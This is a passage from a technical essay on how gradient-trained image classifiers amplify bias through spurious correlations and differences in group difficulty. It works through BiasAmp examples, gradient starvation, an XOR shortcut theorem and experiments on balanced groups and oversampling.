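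BiasAmp = (½ − ε) × error rate on images that break the correlation − (½ + ε) × error rate on images that match it

The table applies this to four imaginary classifiers at ε = 0.25.

| Classifier | Errors on matching images | Errors on breaking images | Accuracy | BiasAmp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by inversion alone | 0% | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Recognises some clothes, otherwise goes by inversion | 0% | 40% | 90% | 0.10 |
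| Ignores inversion, sometimes mistakes the clothes | 10% | 10% | 90% | −0.05 |
| Makes no errors | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The two classifiers in the middle are equally accurate, but one amplifies the bias and the other weakens it. BiasAmp cannot exceed the error rate, so a very accurate network cannot amplify bias much. This may partly explain why Hall and colleagues found that amplification was correlated with accuracy.

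### Stronger correlations, larger models and more data

The networks amplified bias at intermediate values of ε but not at ε = 0. The result at ε = 0 is uninformative, because group and class are independent there and BiasAmp is then always zero. A network could be much less accurate on inverted images and still score zero.

When inversion is strongly correlated with the class, amplification can only be small. A classifier that predicts the class from inversion alone has a BiasAmp of ½ − ε, which falls to zero as ε approaches ½. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut label more easily the better it correlates with the true label. These opposing effects are consistent with amplification peaking at an intermediate correlation.

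As model capacity increased, amplification fell and then rose, with the minimum at an intermediate size. Small networks make more errors, so they can amplify the bias more. If the larger networks were at least as accurate as the intermediate ones, the number of errors cannot explain their greater amplification, and a larger share of their errors must have followed the correlation.

More training images did not steadily reduce amplification or steadily increase it. A theory by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, can account for a fall. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the shortest description of its training labels. The total length is

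bits to describe the rule + number of examples × average bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained

A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe than a complex one but leaves more to explain for each example, so the total description is shorter on small datasets and longer on large ones. For the inverted images, predicting the class from inversion leaves 0.81 bits per label unexplained at ε = 0.25, while recognising the clothes leaves none. If the rule for clothes took 10,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description above about 12,000 images at ε = 0.25, 21,000 at ε = 0.4 and 124,000 at ε = 0.49.

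Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits changed features along the path the theory predicts. But the theory does not explain why amplification would rise with more data, since no rule for these images is more accurate than recognising the clothes. Any rise must have another cause, such as training sets too small for the network to reliably use even the inversion. The theory also does not involve gradient steps, so it would apply to any learner with the same preference for short descriptions.

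The researchers also varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Amplification was lowest at a weight decay of 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, but accuracy was highest at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Tuning for accuracy alone would therefore give a value almost three times too small to minimise amplification. This shows that a training setting can change the disparity even when the data and network stay the same. The result is only indirect evidence about inductive bias, though, because weight decay usually amounts to adding a penalty for large weights to the loss.

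### Early and late in training

Amplification varied greatly during training and was greatest early on. Hall and colleagues explain this by the order in which the network learns.

At first the network can detect neither feature. It soon learns to detect inversion, because inversion is easy to compute and predicts the class for most of the images. It then correctly classifies all the images that match the correlation and misclassifies those that break it. A network that learned only to detect inversion would be in the first row of the table, with the largest BiasAmp possible without errors on matching images.

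From then on, the images that break the correlation have the highest loss and contribute most of the gradient. To classify them correctly, the network has to learn to recognise the clothes, which takes much longer. As it learns to do this, errors that follow the correlation become rarer and BiasAmp falls, as it does between the first two rows of the table.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same order in the training losses on other datasets. The loss on examples that matched the correlation dropped quickly towards zero. The loss on examples that broke it rose at first, and started to fall only when the other loss was close to zero. One would expect this initial rise if the network first learned a rule that misclassifies these examples.

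A slowly learned feature should produce this decline. But amplification may not fall to zero, because a network can fit the exceptions without learning the core feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes networks that had memorised the exceptions. They were often perfectly accurate on minority groups in the training data, but in several cases they correctly classified fewer than 10% of new images in their worst group. The effect was especially strong when the spurious feature was simple, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark.

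Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained a small network on a continuous supply of new artificial examples so that it could not memorise them. Even when the spurious feature agreed with the class 99% of the time (ε = 0.49), it only delayed the network, which eventually learned the core feature perfectly. On datasets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

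They also found that the network does not always learn the two features in separate phases. When the features were built up from simple parts to complex ones, it learned the core and spurious features at the same time. The account of early and late training therefore applies most clearly to a feature like inversion, which a network can learn all at once.

### Swapping group and class

If the order of learning causes the amplification, making the class the easier feature should remove it. Hall and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict whether an image was inverted, with the original classes as the groups. The correlation was exactly as strong as before, but early in training the networks weakened it instead of amplifying it.

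The change of direction is good evidence that the correlation alone does not determine the outcome. The weakening itself is less informative, because ordinary errors can produce it. A classifier that ignores the group and errs equally often on all images has a BiasAmp of −2ε times its error rate, or −0.05 in the third row of the table. Tokas and colleagues correct for this kind of problem by randomly flipping true labels until they are as inaccurate as the predictions. Flipping 10% of the labels would bring the third-row classifier's BiasAmp to exactly zero, but the classifier that relies only on inversion would still show amplification after 25% of the labels were flipped to match its error rate.

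Nam and colleagues had made a similar swap two years earlier and measured accuracy instead. In one dataset, each handwritten digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. In another, each kind of object usually came with one kind of image corruption, such as fog or snow. They trained networks on images with and without these correlations, then compared the two on images without the correlations.

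| Feature to predict | Correlated feature | Accuracy after correlated training | Accuracy after uncorrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100.0% |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation did serious damage only when the networks had to predict the harder feature. The digit networks had three hidden layers of 100 units and were far simpler than the residual networks in the inversion study, so the asymmetry does not depend on very deep networks.

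### Blending two pictures

Swapping the roles compares only two cases. To vary the difficulty gradually, Hall and colleagues used pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and overlaid a picture indicating the group on one indicating the class. For example, the class could be aeroplane and the group bird. A number η sets the strength of the overlay, from 0, where only the aeroplane is visible, to 1, where only the bird is. Amplification occurred primarily when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

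This supports their explanation, but the strongest overlays are a poor test of gradient descent. At η = 1 the picture contains nothing of the class, so even the best possible classifier must use the group, and it reaches the same BiasAmp of ½ − ε as one that ignores the clothes. Just below η = 1, the class picture is so faint that a network with limited data may have to rely on the group too. Amplification is better evidence about gradient descent at moderate values of η, where the class is still easy enough to learn.

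In the corrupted pictures of Nam and colleagues, accuracy on objects fell from 35.4% to 22.7% over four levels of corruption. Heavier corruption is easier to detect, but it also makes the object harder to recognise. Networks trained without the correlation still recognised 80% of the objects, so the corruption had not made them invisible. Changing how much the digits' colours varied, over a tenfold range, had hardly any effect, perhaps because colour was much easier to recognise than shape at every level.

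In their slides, Hall and colleagues write that the work still needs extending to more than two classes and to real-world biases. An experiment by Tokas and colleagues partly addresses real-world biases. They trained networks to predict the sex of people in photographs of everyday scenes, and hid more and more of the person, which forced the networks to rely on the surrounding objects. In a sample where some objects appeared more often with one sex, BiasAmp from object to sex rose as more of the person was hidden. As with the strongest overlays, even an ideal classifier would make more use of the objects once the person was hidden.

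### Better results from the same images

Where the clothes are clearly visible, an optimal classifier would make few errors and so would hardly amplify bias. It would use inversion only in ambiguous cases, such as a shirt that might be a T-shirt. Hall and colleagues do not compare their networks with this optimum. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) makes such a comparison on artificial data, varying how well a feature predicts the class independently of how easily a network can extract it. Deep networks relied more on the easily extracted feature than the optimal classifier did. According to the paper's theory, this is inevitable for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer but not for a linear one, so the type of model is part of the cause.

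A shortage of examples that break the correlation could also be responsible, but Nam and colleagues have evidence that it is not the whole explanation. They trained two networks side by side on the coloured digits. The first used a loss that emphasised the examples it already classified well, which made it rely on colour. The second gave more weight to examples on which the first network's loss was high relative to its own. The second network reached 74.0% accuracy on digits, against 50.3% for ordinary training on the same images. When 99.5% of the images matched the correlation, the figures were 63.4% and 35.3%. Ordinary training had therefore left much of the available information about shape unused. Because the method reweights the examples in the loss, these results do not show what another optimiser would do with the original loss.

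The inversion study leaves the same gap. Its networks amplified bias more at some points in training than at others, although the data and model stayed the same, so the training procedure must contribute. The order of learning also predicts the direction of the effect. But Hall and colleagues trained every model with SGD, so they cannot tell whether another method would have learned the features in the same order. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry with Adam, so the asymmetry is not unique to SGD, though Adam also follows gradients. The choice of optimiser can still matter. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), SGD did better than a newer optimiser called Muon on digits marked with a faint spurious pixel, and worse when the pixel was bright.

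## Why gradient descent learns the simpler feature first

In the experiments on inverted images, networks detected inversion long before they could recognise the clothes. A linear model with two weights behaves similarly, and it is small enough that we can calculate the effect on each group.

### Two features and two weights

Code both the class y and the group attribute a as −1 or +1, with the two classes equally common. Let a equal y with probability α, which is above one half. Each example has two features:

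core feature = b_c y

spurious feature = b_s a

The positive numbers b_c and b_s are the strengths of the features. The model's score is w_c b_c y + w_s b_s a, and its prediction is the sign of the score. In majority examples a = y, and in minority examples a = −y. An example's margin is y times its score, which is positive when the prediction is correct:

majority margin M = b_c w_c + b_s w_s

minority margin N = b_c w_c − b_s w_s

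The logistic loss of an example is log(1 + exp(−margin)). If both weights start at zero, every margin is zero and every example has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. At that point the loss has a slope of −1/2, so gradient flow on the whole population gives

dw_c/dt = b_c / 2

dw_s/dt = b_s (2α − 1) / 2

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority's share minus the minority's, because the two groups pull w_s in opposite directions. Putting these rates into the margins gives

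dM/dt = (b_c² + b_s²(2α − 1)) / 2

dN/dt = (b_c² − b_s²(2α − 1)) / 2

The strengths are squared because a stronger feature's weight grows faster and each unit of that weight changes the score more. With b_c = 1, b_s = 2 and α = 0.9, the majority's margin initially rises at a rate of 2.1 while the minority's falls at a rate of 1.1, so the minority's loss increases from the start of training. In general, this happens when b_s²(2α − 1) is greater than b_c². If the spurious feature is twice as strong as the core one, a majority of more than 62.5% is enough.

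The equations for the rest of training separate the influence of each group. Let s(m) = 1/(1 + exp(m)) be the pull of an example with margin m, which is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example and close to 0 for a confidently correct one. Then

dM/dt = α(b_c² + b_s²) s(M) + (1 − α)(b_c² − b_s²) s(N)

dN/dt = α(b_c² − b_s²) s(M) + (1 − α)(b_c² + b_s²) s(N)

In the numerical example, each minority point contributes +5 to the change in the minority's margin, and each majority point contributes −3. All points have equal weight at the start of training, so the minority's margin falls because majority points are nine times as numerous.

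If the two features are equally strong, b_c² − b_s² is zero and neither group's examples affect the other group's margin. The minority's margin then rises from the beginning, but more slowly than the majority's. In this example, a developer could make the features equally strong by dividing each by its standard deviation. This wouldn't work for photographs, because the type of clothing is not a separate input that the developer could rescale.

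### A temporary harm

As the model becomes confident about the majority examples, they contribute less to the gradient, and the minority examples gradually outweigh them. The table below shows the numerical solution over the course of training for b_c = 1, b_s = 2 and α = 0.9. The last column shows how large the core weight would be without the spurious feature.

| Training time | Majority margin | Minority margin | Core weight | Core weight without the spurious feature |
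|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | −0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.54 | −0.50 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 2.94 | −0.01 | 1.46 | 2.07 |
| 20 | 3.54 | 0.94 | 2.24 | 2.90 |

The minority's margin reaches its minimum of about −0.71 around time 2.3. Until shortly after time 9, the model misclassifies every minority example and no majority example, which gives a BiasAmp of 0.10 from group to class. After that it makes no errors.

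The maximum-margin solution confirms that the harm does not return. For this data it is the shortest pair of weights that satisfies

b_c w_c + b_s w_s ≥ 1 and b_c w_c − b_s w_s ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions shows that w_c must be at least 1/b_c. Setting w_c = 1/b_c and w_s = 0 satisfies both, so the solution uses only the core feature, however strong the spurious feature is and however small the minority, as long as the training data contains at least one minority example. Without one, only the first condition remains and the solution is proportional to (b_c, b_s). If b_c = 1 and b_s = 2, the model then misclassifies the minority permanently.

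This small model meets the baseline test for attributing the disparity to gradient descent. The best possible classifier makes no errors, the model can represent it, and the calculation uses the whole population, so a shortage of examples doesn't cause the disparity. Before time 9, the disparity comes entirely from the path that training takes. That path has a single turning point here, but the preferred group can change more than once when groups differ in several ways.

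### Networks that never learn the complex feature

The two-weight model can fit the minority only by using the core feature. Larger networks can also memorise individual examples, and then the harm may last. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, generated data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and many complex features that each allowed 100%. Networks trained with SGD ignored the complex features and reached only about 95% on new examples, even after a search over step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay. But they classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly, so they had evidently memorised many of the examples that the simple feature could not classify. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples, so neither the sample size nor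 the model had limited their accuracy.

A likely reason is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes almost no gradient for learning another. The last two columns of the table show a mild case, in which the core weight at time 9 is about 30% smaller than without the spurious feature.

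*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens when a linearised network is trained with the logistic loss and weight decay on two coupled features of unequal strength. Despite the name, the theorem is not specific to gradient descent. It describes the minimum of a penalised loss, which is unique in a linearised network, so any optimiser that converged would reach it.

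The paper's CelebA experiment is closer to a practical harm. The classifier had to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% in the worst group. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which discourages the network from becoming very confident through one feature, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. The images therefore contained much more usable information about the minority than ordinary training had extracted. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because the new penalty changed the loss and its settings were tuned separately for each class.

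Qiu and colleagues calculate how severe the starvation is. Suppose part of a network has already learned to make the best use of the spurious feature alone. The majority's margin is then log(α/(1 − α)) and the minority's is the negative of that. A majority example pulls with a force of 1 − α and a minority example with a force of α. Weighted by their shares of the data, the groups contribute equally:

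majority: α × (1 − α)

minority: (1 − α) × α

The total is 2α(1 − α), compared with 1/2 without the correlation, so the gradient for the core feature is multiplied by 4α(1 − α). At α = 0.9 it is 36% of its normal size, and at α = 0.99 only 4%. The core feature still grows, and the small minority now supplies half of the gradient that drives it.

They also use parities to explain why gradient descent learns the spurious feature first. A parity is the product of several inputs that are each −1 or +1, and it becomes more complex as it includes more inputs. At the start of training, the gradient towards a parity shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each additional input in it, where n is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, if the core feature multiplies two more inputs than the spurious feature, its initial gradient would be about a hundred times smaller, before allowing for the imperfect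 correlation.

### The same calculation for very wide networks

Two papers from 2026 extend this work. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse extremely wide networks whose parameters barely move. Training such a network depends on its kernel, a function that gives the effect of a gradient step on one example on the score of another. They assume that separate parameters handle the core and spurious parts of the input, and that the kernel for two examples is

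β_c y y′ + β_s a a′

They prove that when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, the majority's expected margin is positive and the minority's is negative for an initial period. In the two-weight model, the kernel is the dot product of two inputs, b_c² y y′ + b_s² a a′. So β_c = b_c² and β_s = b_s², and their condition is the same as the one derived above.

The paper does not keep to this notation. In a more general version, where each example has its own strengths, the kernel contains products of two β values, so β there corresponds to b. β also corresponds to b in the paper's test on artificial data, which puts β directly into the inputs but still states the condition without squares. Omitting the squares matters near the threshold. If the spurious input is twice as large as the core one and α = 0.7, the minority's margin starts to fall at a rate of 0.3, but the condition without squares gives 0.8 < 1 and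 predicts no initial harm.

In the general version, whether a minority example's loss rises at first depends on the mix of feature strengths in that example, so a network can learn some minority examples immediately while getting others wrong.

Fazla and Hashemi also calculate how the groups' margins accelerate at the start. With r = 2α − 1, the results are

majority: −[β_c² + β_c β_s r² + r(β_c β_s + β_s²)] / 8

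minority: −[β_c² + β_c β_s r² − r(β_c β_s + β_s²)] / 8

For the numerical example (β_c = 1, β_s = 4, r = 0.8), these are about −2.4 and +1.6. They describe the second result as the minority accelerating, which is easy to misread. The minority's margin is falling at that moment, so a positive acceleration means that the fall is slowing. The formulas imply that whenever the minority's margin begins by falling, its acceleration is positive.

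Researchers trained a 50-layer residual network on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone. They then used the two features' separate learning curves to select a tenth of the training images, keeping many in which the background did not match the bird. Training on this selection raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%. The full set therefore already contained the information needed to do better, although the experiment changed the composition of the data and not the optimiser.

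### A theorem about a shortcut in XOR

The kernel analysis leaves out how ordinary networks change their internal features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows those changes through a whole training run for one problem.

Each input is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, all −1 or +1. The class is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are equal. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). Neither x₁ nor x₂ predicts the class by itself, and no linear classifier can compute the rule. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature and equals the class with probability α. The remaining numbers are random noise.

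The network has one hidden layer of p neurons and computes

f(x) = average over neurons of a_j max(0, w_j · x)

SGD trains both a_j and w_j on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the network cannot memorise. The theorem requires small initial weights of size θ, a small step size η, many more than log⁵ d neurons, and batches much larger than d log⁶(d)/θ². It also requires the minority's share, 1 − α, to be much smaller than 1/log d, so this share approaches zero as d grows.

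Under these conditions, after a number of steps of order log(d)/η or slightly fewer, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d increases. Earlier work showed that the same kind of network learns XOR from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no spurious feature. That many examples are not enough when the spurious feature is present.

The proof follows the weights through three phases.

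1. **The signs align.** While the network's output is near zero, all examples pull about equally hard. A neuron's weight on x₃ grows if it has the same sign as the neuron's output weight a_j. If the signs differ, it shrinks and soon changes sign.
2. **The spurious weights take off.** They then grow exponentially. The core weights can grow at a similar percentage rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. The reason is that x₃ affects a neuron's output whenever the neuron is active, while XOR can influence training only when x₁ and x₂ decide whether the neuron is active. In a randomly initialised neuron, the noise nearly always decides that.
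3. **The spurious weights slow down and the core weights stay small.** The network now predicts x₃ for almost every input. Majority margins gather around some value γ and minority margins around −γ. The spurious weights keep growing as long as 1/(1 + exp(−γ)) is below α, and the assumption of a tiny minority ensures that this lasts for the rest of the run. Over the same period the core weights hardly grow, because the bound on their growth contains the factor exp(−γ), so it tightens as the network becomes more confident. This is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features.

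The theorem covers only a limited number of steps, so it does not establish whether the network learns XOR later. If the minority keeps a fixed share of the data, the spurious weights should stop growing at γ = log(α/(1 − α)), the level that Qiu and colleagues assume. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority, some neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still retained the spurious feature, with some neurons specialising in x₃ and others in XOR.

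LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with a calculation for a single idealised neuron. Once the spurious weight has settled, the core weight grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2α(1 − α) log(α/(1 − α))

and it overtakes the spurious weight after a time of log(√γ / initial core weight) / R. If the core weight starts at 0.001, this takes about 18 units of time with a minority of 10%, 84 with a minority of 1%, and 571 with a minority of 0.1%. (One unit is 1/η steps.) For a fixed minority and an endless supply of data, the likely answer is therefore "later" and not "never", but nobody has proved this for the whole network. With a limited dataset, the memorising networks of Shah and colleagues are a warning that the core feature may not arrive at all.

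### Whether "simple" just means "learned first"

If researchers call a feature simple because networks learn it early, the claim that networks learn simple features first is true by definition and explains nothing. This objection has some force, because Qiu and colleagues explicitly measure a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) observe in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has no general, rigorous definition even of a feature, which is why earlier demonstrations used artificial images whose features were obvious.

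Several definitions avoid the circle because they can be applied before any training:

- Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs in order to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature.
- *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) uses the lowest degree of polynomial that can approximate the boundary. As the researchers made the core boundary more complex, a model of fixed size relied more on the spurious feature.
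- Research summarised by Bell and Sagun uses frequency, and finds that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

The objection also doesn't apply to the XOR theorem, because x₃ is a linear feature and XOR a quadratic one however the network is trained. Nor does it apply to the parities Qiu and colleagues use, because the number of inputs a parity multiplies determines its complexity, whatever the paper's general definition of complexity.

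None of these definitions predicts the order of learning in every case. In the two-weight model, both features need a single straight boundary and a polynomial of degree one, yet gradient descent favours the spurious feature because its values are larger. Strength in the kernel sense covers that case and can be calculated from an untrained network. But it is almost a learning speed by definition, and Fazla and Hashemi leave the strengths of real features unknown. For photographs, where nobody can count the pieces in the boundary between landbirds and waterbirds, the practical option is to train a separate model on each feature or group and measure how well it does. This still relies on training, but it isn't circular as long as the separate results are used to predict what happens when one model has to learn both.

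## Balanced groups that differ in difficulty

In the experiments and models so far, amplification between groups depended on a correlation between group and class that did not hold for some examples. Bell and Sagun removed this correlation and made the groups equally large to test whether a network would still neglect a group merely because it was harder to classify. They use the term "difficulty disparity" for the gap that results when the easy and hard parts of a dataset coincide with demographic groups.

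### Joining an easy pair and a hard pair

Bell and Sagun built their main test from CIFAR-100, the dataset of small photographs Hall and colleagues also used. They took one pair of classes that a network can easily tell apart and one pair it tends to confuse, then joined the two pairs into a single binary task.

Suppose the easy pair is apples and buses and the hard pair is oaks and maples. In the joint task, class 0 contains the apples and oaks, and class 1 contains the buses and maples. An image's group is the pair it comes from. Each group supplies half of each class, so neither group is a minority, and knowing an image's group does not help predict its class.

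On this task, an ideal classifier would have an amplification factor k (the joint accuracy gap divided by the separate one) of about 1. A clear photograph of a tree cannot belong to the pair of apples and buses, so the classifier could recognise which pair an image belongs to and then apply the best rule for that pair. It could therefore do well on the easy group without losing accuracy on the hard one.

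### Opposite results from two networks

ResNet-18 widened the gap (k = 1.19 ± 0.12), while LeNet, a much smaller convolutional network with a 1990s design, narrowed it (k = 0.84 ± 0.04). Both networks learn by gradient descent, so gradient descent alone does not guarantee amplification.

A weak network may learn too little about either group for a large gap to develop, so LeNet's result does not show that it performed well on the hard group. For example, if separate models reach 75% and 65% and the shared model reaches 68% and 59.6%, k is 0.84 although both groups are worse off. A network that guessed at random would have a k of zero. A low k is therefore a good result only if accuracy does not fall.

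A k above 1 can also be misread as showing that joint training harmed the hard group. If joint training raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy group and from 80% to 82% on the hard group, k is 1.3, but both groups improved. Bell and Sagun describe networks as prioritising the simple group at the expense of the complex one. In the ordinary sense, joint training comes at the hard group's expense only if that group's accuracy is lower than under separate training, and k does not measure this.

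Bell and Sagun also found that k fell towards 1 as they widened networks by giving each layer more units. This seems to conflict with the higher factor for ResNet-18 than for LeNet, but both results could be explained if amplification is greatest at an intermediate capacity. A very weak network would learn neither group, a stronger one would learn mainly the easy group, and a wide enough one would learn both. This is an interpretation, since LeNet and ResNet-18 differ in far more than width.

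### During training

The factor peaked near 1.2 early in training and later levelled off just above 1. This is what one would expect if the network learns the easy group sooner and then partly catches up on the hard one. Most of the amplification was temporary, so stopping training early would have left more of it.

Weight decay had no effect on k, although it had changed BiasAmp on the inverted images, where errors could follow a correlation. Penalizing the size of the gradient brought k below 1.

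The disparity therefore depends on more than the data and the network. But the penalty also changes the loss that training minimises, so the experiment does not show whether another optimiser would have reduced k with the original loss. As with LeNet, a factor below 1 could also come from lower accuracy on the easy group.

### What a shared boundary can explain

A small calculation, which is not in the paper, separates the effect of the training path from the effect of sharing one model. Let the class y be −1 or +1, and give each example two features, x₁ and x₂, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. The features have these averages:

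easy group: (2y, 0)

hard group: (0, y)

The groups and classes are equally large. A linear model predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its accuracies are

easy group: Φ(2w₁ / ‖w‖)

hard group: Φ(w₂ / ‖w‖)

where Φ is again the standard normal probability. Separate models would use only the feature that matters for their group. A shared linear model has to compromise, because each feature is pure noise for the other group.

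If logistic regression starts from zero, its first gradient step moves the weights in the direction of the average of yx, which is (2, 1). The stronger signal of the easy group immediately tilts the boundary in its favour. At the minimum of the loss, the weights satisfy

w₁ / w₂ = 2 S_easy / S_hard

where S is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong class. At the start both values of S are 1/2, so the ratio is 2. At the minimum they are about 0.15 and 0.30, so the easy examples pull half as hard and the two weights are almost equal.

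| Classifier | Accuracy on the easy group | Accuracy on the hard group | Gap in points | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 97.7% | 84.1% | 13.6 | – |
| Shared model after one step | 96.3% | 67.3% | 29.1 | 2.14 |
| Shared model at the minimum of the loss | 92.1% | 76.1% | 16.0 | 1.18 |
| Most accurate shared linear model | 91.9% | 76.3% | 15.6 | 1.15 |

The calculation uses the whole population, so a shortage of examples does not contribute to the gap. After one step, most of the excess gap is due to gradient descent, because a shared linear model could do much better for the hard group. At the end of training, almost all of the remaining excess is due to the model. Any optimiser that reached the minimum would give the same k of 1.18, and even the most accurate linear model would have a k of 1.15.

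The real networks showed a similar early peak and later decline, although the similarity between 1.18 and ResNet-18's factor is a coincidence. Their behaviour with width is also consistent with this explanation, because a wide network can distinguish the groups and use different features for each, rather than features that are a compromise between them.

Bell and Sagun's models include a support vector machine (SVM), which is a partial check on the role of SGD. A standard SVM has a convex loss, so different solvers that run to completion should reach equally good minima. If the SVM amplifies difficulty, SGD cannot be necessary for the effect. If it does not, the type of model could still be the reason, as the contrast between LeNet and ResNet-18 illustrates.

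### Does the amount of data explain it?

Joint and separate training also differ in sample size. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a model for one pair can use 1,000 images and a model for both pairs can use 2,000. k may therefore reflect the difference in the amount of data as much as the difference in training method.

In its simplest form, this objection predicts a change in the wrong direction. The joint model has as many images of each group as that group's separate model had, plus the other group's images. Suppose each group's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of useful examples. If the other group's images are useless, n stays the same and k is 1. If they are as useful as the group's own, n doubles, both error rates fall by 19% and k is 0.81. More data would therefore explain LeNet's narrower gap better than ResNet-18's wider one.

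Unequal benefits could still raise k. Training on images of oaks and maples might help the network classify apples and buses, but not the other way around. The easy group would then gain more from joint training, even if the groups did not compete.

Giving all three models the same total number of images would not resolve the question, because the joint model would have half as many images of each group as the corresponding separate model. Under the same assumptions, with no benefit from the other group's images, both error rates would rise by 23% and k would be 1.23. A shortage of data alone would therefore produce about as much amplification as ResNet-18 showed. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of images from each group separately and check whether k exceeds what the learning curves predict.

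The amount of data can even reverse whether mixed or single-group training works better. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained networks on patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or a mixture, with matched numbers of positive and negative examples. One task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They scored the models by average precision, which is highest when the model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one.

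With 100 positive examples, the network trained on X-rays of both age groups scored 0.538 on a test set of all ages. Training only on younger patients gave 0.596, and training only on older patients scored 0.105 higher than training on both groups. With 300 positive examples, training on both groups scored 0.030 higher than training only on younger patients, and with 500 neither single-group model had a significant advantage. On retinal images, training on both groups did better than training only on older patients at 300 positive examples, but there were no significant differences at 100 or 400.

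These experiments do not measure k, because the scores cover all ages together. The confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about the test patients but not variation between training runs, so some of the reversals could be due to chance in training. Still, the reversals are a reason not to treat a factor measured at one sample size as a fixed property of a network.

### Faces and household objects

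Bell and Sagun looked for the same effect in two collections of real photographs. FairFace contains faces that annotators labelled by apparent race, gender and age. Dollar Street contains pictures of everyday objects from homes around the world with very different incomes. Even with balanced groups, they found amplified gaps in both collections, but joint training made the gap smaller in some comparisons.

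The mixed results are unsurprising, because these groups have more in common than the CIFAR-100 pairs do. Learning to tell apart faces in one group is likely to help a network with faces in another. Stoves in poor and rich households may look different, but they have the same label and often some of the same parts. Joint training can therefore help the harder group through shared features while also exposing it to competition from the easier one, and k reflects only the net effect.

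*Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (2024) gives a medical example in which the net effect favoured the harder group. Models performed best for each sex when they trained only on patients of that sex, but these models did significantly worse for women than for men. When the training data contained equal numbers of both, there was no significant difference between the sexes. Joint training thus appears to have narrowed the gap, but a hospital that chose a model only for its small gap could serve both sexes less well.

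### More examples of the harder group

If equal numbers lead to unequal accuracy, developers can try giving the harder group more than an equal share. Bell and Sagun considered two such remedies for people annotated as Black in FairFace. One was to use about 1.6 times as much data for this group, and the other was to oversample, which shows the model the group's existing images more often.

In the linear model above, the two remedies have the same effect, because only each group's share of the loss matters. If the hard group has 1.6 times as many examples as the easy one, the first step moves the model's weights towards (2, 1.6) instead of (2, 1). After that step, accuracy is 94.1% on the easy group and 73.4% on the hard one, and k falls from 2.14 to 1.52. On a finite dataset the remedies differ, because new photographs add information, whereas repeating existing ones only makes errors on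 them count for more. A large network may respond by memorising the repeated photographs.

*Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) independently supports over-representing the harder group. They trained 50-layer residual networks to tell blond from other hair in CelebA, starting from a pool with equally many images for each combination of sex and hair colour. Men were harder to classify, and training on 80% men and 20% women reduced the gap by 3.4 points compared with an equal split and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%. For chest X-rays, where women were slightly harder to classify, the best mixture was 40% men and 60% women.

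In artificial data, the researchers controlled difficulty directly by flipping some of one group's training labels. With no flipped labels, a 50–50 split between the groups was best. As they flipped more, the noisier group's share in the best split grew. The split with the smallest gap between groups also had the highest overall accuracy, so here the developer did not have to choose between fairness and average performance.

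In another of their artificial datasets, the two groups needed boundaries at different angles. The network's loss included an ℓ1 penalty, which favours boundaries parallel to an axis, and accuracy was lower for the group whose boundary was tilted. This disparity also arose on balanced data from a preference for some solutions, but here the researchers had added that preference explicitly through the penalty. Simplicity bias can therefore produce a gap even when it is not an implicit effect of gradient descent.

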